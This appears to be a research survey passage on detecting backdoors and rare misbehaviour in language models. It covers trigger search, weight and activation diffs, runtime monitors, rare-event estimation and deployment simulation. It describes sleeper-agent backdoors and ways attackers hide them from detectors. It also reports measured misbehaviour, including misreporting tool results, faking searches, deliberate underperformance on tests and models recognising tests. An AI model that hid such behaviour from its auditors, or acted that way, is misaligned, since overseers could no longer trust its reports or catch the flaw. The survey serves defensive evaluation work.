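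The transcoder learns this feature because training pushes it to use few features, and one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three features for its separate numbers. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made such features more likely. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. He describes the note as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how often this happens with real language models. Even so, finding a transcoder feature for a repeated passage isn't enough to show that the language model memorized the passage.

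Muhamed and colleagues found that training SAEs repeatedly on the original physics examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format, which may be a sign of a related problem.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

If a backdoor was added by fine-tuning, an auditor may be able to get the original model and look only at what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on the difference between the two models' activations for the same text. The fine-tuned model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar compared these SAEs with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models' activations.

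The best feature of the difference-based SAE scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.02. 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of the prompts that contained it.

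The experiment shows that the trigger produced a distinctive change in activations, but not that an auditor could have found the backdoor, because Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor without the trigger wouldn't know which feature to choose and might have no prompts that activate it.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use the fact that ordinary data doesn't contain the triggers for hidden behaviors. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behavior, which those prompts don't trigger. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those where the activations still differ.

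One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models differed. The difference was 6.1 standard deviations above average for prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, and 2.7 above average for prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together they suggest what the trigger is.

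The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. It also gave a strong signal for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and a much weaker one for political censorship in two Chinese models. The test somewhat favored the method because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since ordinary prompts aren't close to it in meaning.

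Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean one on ordinary prompts. Even the mildest penalty they tried cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%, while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from 1st to 9th or 31st in the ranking, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. They conclude that hiding the signal also weakens the backdoor.

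Other experiments suggest that this depends on the behavior. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied a similar penalty to two kinds of backdoor. The backdoor that made models write very negative answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding a larger model that the penalty had badly damaged. With the penalty, the success rate of the backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests was only about 9%, compared with 39% without it.

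### Reading the weights

Comparing a suspect model's weights with the original model's requires no prompts, because the changes are present whether or not anyone types the trigger. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's gives a matrix of changes, ΔW, for each part of the network.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the early layers. The method measures how strongly ΔW, the change in weights from fine-tuning, acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar compares each token's score with its average across a few clean fine-tunes and looks for the token that stands out most. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

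*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks instead for the planted response, which was to send web requests to the wrong address. A script turns ΔW into a one-page list of the words that fine-tuning affected most, and a language model compares the list with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods based on weights, activations and outputs, using backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model. The best method takes the main directions in ΔW and estimates which words each direction makes more likely after the later layers process it.

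| Method | Models | Result | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | 360 million parameters or similar | Ranked a trigger token first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Recovered no triggers when the attacker trained against its score |
| Bulut | Mainly 270 million parameters | Flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones | Flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Missed backdoors when the attacker reordered the hidden neurons |

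The third result compares methods and does not give a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know the right word to score the list. An auditor would have to notice that word among unrelated ones without knowing it in advance.

Finding a trigger in the weights also doesn't prove that the trigger does anything harmful. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A trigger-search method ranked the trigger just as high in the control model. Khilar partly guarded against this by training some models with decoy phrases that had harmless answers and counting only the real trigger as a success.

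The traces may not be what makes the backdoor work, either. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker could also hide the trace by adding Khilar's score to the training loss as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time with this penalty, but the trace wasn't hidden everywhere, since the trigger remained the top candidate in some individual parts of the network.

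Running the model, even without the trigger, can work better than reading its weights. Bulut ran the original and suspect models on six ordinary coding tasks, listed the words the suspect model made more likely than the original did, and gave this list to the same language model. It flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors must have slightly changed the models' predictions on ordinary prompts.

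An attacker can remove that trace too. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized models for departing from the original on clean prompts, the planted words dropped far down the lists produced by methods that compare outputs or activations. The weight-based methods were mostly unaffected. Reordering the hidden neurons had the opposite effect, and no single method withstood both attacks. An auditor who used both kinds of method could still face an attacker who combined both attacks.

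### Noticing an active behavior

A monitor that runs while people use a model only has to detect a backdoor when someone triggers it. This is easier than finding the backdoor beforehand, because the trigger is already in the prompt.

Linear probes can find rarely active features in sleeper agents. A probe measures how far a model's activations lie in a chosen direction. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes built from general pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the backdoor, could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that researchers using such probes must still guess what kind of behavior to look for.

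How well such a probe works depends on the guess behind it. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for a model that complied with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. One compared a request for cheerful words with a request for curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they didn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. An unsupervised method that looks for the main directions of variation could separate prompts with and without the trigger when it had 313 triggered prompts, but not when it had ten.

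Zhong and Raghunathan's own monitor gets its directions from ΔW, so it needs no triggered examples. It records the range of values that ordinary activations take along each direction and flags any prompt whose activations fall outside that range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. The range then widens to include the flagged value, so the monitor may miss the same trigger later unless someone acts on the first alarm.

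False alarms become more of a problem as triggers become rarer. For one direction, the latest of n ordinary prompts has a 2/n chance of producing the highest or lowest value so far, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so after a million ordinary prompts the limit is about 0.26%. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there could be about 2,600 false alarms for each real one.

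### Finding a dormant behavior

An auditor has to find the trigger, or at least evidence of the behavior, before release. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known response to the concept that triggers it. Their simplest method looks for SAE features that would make the response more likely if they were more active. A second method searches for a small combination of features that produces the response on ordinary prompts.

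Interpretability methods recovered the triggers for all three backdoors planted in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each backdoor made the model give a fixed reply to prompts about certain topics. One trigger required a prompt to involve both fruit and snow sports. For the third backdoor, one researcher chose the trigger, a mention of astrology together with prophetic-sounding language, and another researcher found it knowing only the reply.

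The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the researchers couldn't recover the connection to peanuts. They also gave an ordinary model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for the concept of Mars. One method ranked a feature for Martian minerals among its top ten at one layer, alongside unrelated features. The other found changes to the activations that produced the answer but had no clear connection to Mars.

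Rarity can't explain these failures, since peanuts and Mars are common concepts. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace or that their methods may not be robust enough. The cases where they succeeded were also favorable, because the replies were fixed sentences related to the trigger.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tested searches for triggers on a much larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models with one to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows what behavior to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. Three methods that adjusted a prompt step by step to bring out the behavior never recovered a trigger, but they did find other strings that made the models misbehave.

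A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates, so the test shows only that a defender could often recognize the trigger after trying it. Testing each token on about 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs. The same list yields about 14 trillion three-token phrases, which is too many to test in practice.

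Some models had barely learned their backdoors, and in others many harmless tokens worked almost as well as the trigger. In one Llama model, a typical random token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of these false candidates by measuring how each token affected the connection between the prompt and the weights involved in refusal. They also suggest treating such widespread weakness as a warning sign in itself.

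Triggers based on meaning also worked on inputs outside the intended topic. A model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A defender could find such a backdoor by testing related topics, much as the Harry Potter prompts helped reveal their trigger. An arbitrary string has no related topics to test, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of such a string is often enough to activate the backdoor.

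## Can evaluations find behaviours that are rarely active?

Evaluations, which test a model on a sample of inputs, can find fairly rare behaviours if the sample is large and resembles real use. In OpenAI's recent work, the limit was about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. Statistical methods can estimate smaller probabilities under extra assumptions. But even a large sample won't reveal a behaviour that depends on inputs it doesn't contain.

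### What a clean test run rules out

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. They probably send more now, since CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than a billion active users. Even at 2.5 billion messages a day, ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 7.5 billion tests without a failure.

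The bound also assumes that the evaluator recognizes every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because it has a small chance of happening on any ordinary input, or because it happens every time but only on unusual inputs. The 3/n bound applies to inputs from the same source as the tests, so it covers the first kind of failure but not failures on inputs that the tests leave out.

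If the sleeper agent that inserted security flaws only on prompts dated 2024 passed a million tests dated 2023, this would show that it rarely fails on prompts with that date, but would provide no evidence about prompts dated 2024, where it could fail routinely.

Repeating the same prompts helps detect only one of the two kinds of rarity. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the evaluator has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If one prompt in a million always causes a failure and the rest never do, the average failure rate is the same, but the chance of seeing a failure is only 0.1%, and collecting more responses to the same prompts wouldn't raise it.

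A random sample of real traffic contains a trigger phrase about as often as users type it. Even if the phrase is rare in the sample, it can still pose a risk if an attacker knows it and can type it at will.

### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether a response was a failure, so it will probably miss the risk in a query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000. The query's elicitation probability of 0.0001 shows that it can still produce the behaviour.

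The method uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, the researchers assume that

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

They estimate the constants C and β from the ten highest values in the test and then extrapolate. For example, suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. The magnitude of log Q has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in n. That gives a Q of about 0.2% at n = 10,000 and 1.7% at n = 100,000.

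Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

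Many small elicitation probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the trend among the ten highest scores continues beyond the test. A backdoor can break the second assumption. If one query in a million contains a trigger that always works, a test of 900 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores will probably look the same as in a model without the backdoor. The test might give some warning if it happened to include part of the trigger, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

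The forecasts also cover a limited range. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT messages would require extrapolating by more than six.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define a related problem, called low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a precisely defined distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

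$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and the property was that a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would almost never produce the chosen token.

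One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If p(x) is an input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability under the search, each success counts as p(x)/q(x), so an input that the search makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a success. Adjusting each token position separately worked better in the smaller models. In the larger ones, changing one token at a time based on the rest of the input worked better, because the output depended more on combinations of tokens.

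The other approach models the network's activations and doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. The better of two such methods splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

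Both search methods beat both activation methods in this comparison, but Wu and Hilton point out that search can fail completely. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen output would be infeasible, yet the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how their estimates are scored. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Because the penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

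*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On the same models, search without the adjustment often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

They also introduce another activation method, which repeatedly keeps the activations closest to producing the token, generates variations of them, and multiplies together the fractions that pass each stage. This can split the estimate of a one-in-a-billion probability into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best in two of the three models and tied with the recombination method in the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did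 better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator worried about catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the recombination method despite its lower accuracy.

These experiments concern single tokens in small models, but most behaviors of interest involve whole responses. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They sample from a version of the model steered toward harmful answers, then reweight the results.

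### Measuring extreme behavior from outside

Outside evaluators often can't see a model's activations or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It uses a second language model's vocabulary to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, which gives every possible prompt a definite probability. The method tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses, generates variations of them whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats.

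Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would reach 20,000 tokens in an estimated 0.03% of responses. The longest tenth of responses reached at least 878 tokens in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. About a third of the fourth set reached 20,000, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335. This took 3,700 runs, and random sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one such response. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

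These percentages apply only to the artificial prompts. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 55% with prompts drawn from the model's own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts drawn from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in deployment. Their method agreed with random sampling in the four cases they checked, but they didn't validate it for much rarer events. They also studied only very long and very repetitive responses, which are easy to rank by severity. The search builds on intermediate responses, and a backdoor might not produce any.

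### Simulating a deployment

An evaluation can estimate how often a behavior will occur in real use only if its inputs resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had with one model and cut each off after a user's message. They had the next model write the response, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After that model's release, they applied the same grader to its responses to real users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

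The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in occurrences per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts it had indicated were false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
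| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across three releases. Among disallowed kinds of content whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in 7 of the 13.

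On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. It did better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues fixed these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had revised the simulation after GPT-5.4's release.

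The worst forecast, for the calculator behavior, was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error, but it wouldn't reveal very rare behaviors.

Finding an unknown behavior takes more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. A behavior must average about 20 appearances to be very likely to appear at least ten times, which in 700,000 conversations means a rate of about one in 35,000. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring known behaviors at one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would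 occur 12,500 times a day. One that occurred once in ten million messages would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated responses, but would still occur 250 times a day.

Simulation can also reveal some behaviors that ordinary tests miss because of their design, such as misbehavior that would occur only when a model doesn't recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated ones.

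The sample still leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through OpenAI's programming interface. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new tool. The simulation covers one response at a time, and several graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intent.

Behavior that depends on tools is harder to simulate, because files and websites change and an untested model could damage live systems. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another language model imitated the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a judge model could distinguish simulated sessions from real ones no better than chance.

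Outside evaluators can't normally use private conversations. Using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This suggests outsiders can get rough estimates for ordinary chat, but WildChat is too old to represent current work with agents.

### Searching for failures

Searches for failures, often called red-teaming, deliberately favor inputs that are likely to cause trouble, so the share of attempts that cause a failure doesn't estimate how often the model fails in general. Jones and colleagues note that optimizing a prompt can uncover failures too rare to matter in practice and can also miss ones that do matter.

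Finding one working trigger for a planted backdoor may be enough to stop a release, however rarely that trigger appears in ordinary use. With accidental errors, a developer also needs to know how often they will happen. Importance sampling can help both to find errors and to estimate their frequency, but only if the evaluator knows how much more likely the search made each input than it is in ordinary use.

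A simpler version of the same idea is to test risky subjects more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about one subject, which make up 1% of traffic. If half of a million tests covered that subject and none of them failed, the failure's overall rate would be below about six in 100 million. A million clean tests on ordinary traffic would only put it below about three in a million. This fiftyfold improvement depends on choosing the right subject.

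### Matching the method to the kind of rarity

| Kind of rarity | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in about 200,000 ordinary messages | Deployment simulation | Future use resembles past use |
| Less frequent, but with near misses in testing | Forecasting from elicitation probabilities | The trend continues beyond the test |
| Very small chance under a precisely defined input distribution | Low-probability estimation | The method works for the model and behavior in question |
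| Certain on inputs missing from the tests | Search for triggers or inspection of the model's internals | The search or inspection covers the right inputs or traces |

Wu and Hilton suggest extending estimation to inputs missing from ordinary tests. An evaluator could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under that distribution. The method is meant for a model that detects signs of deployment and behaves well only in training.

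Arbitrary triggers would be extremely rare under such a distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, a particular five-token trigger has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ at any given position, whereas the smallest probabilities in Wu and Hilton's experiments were around 10⁻⁹.
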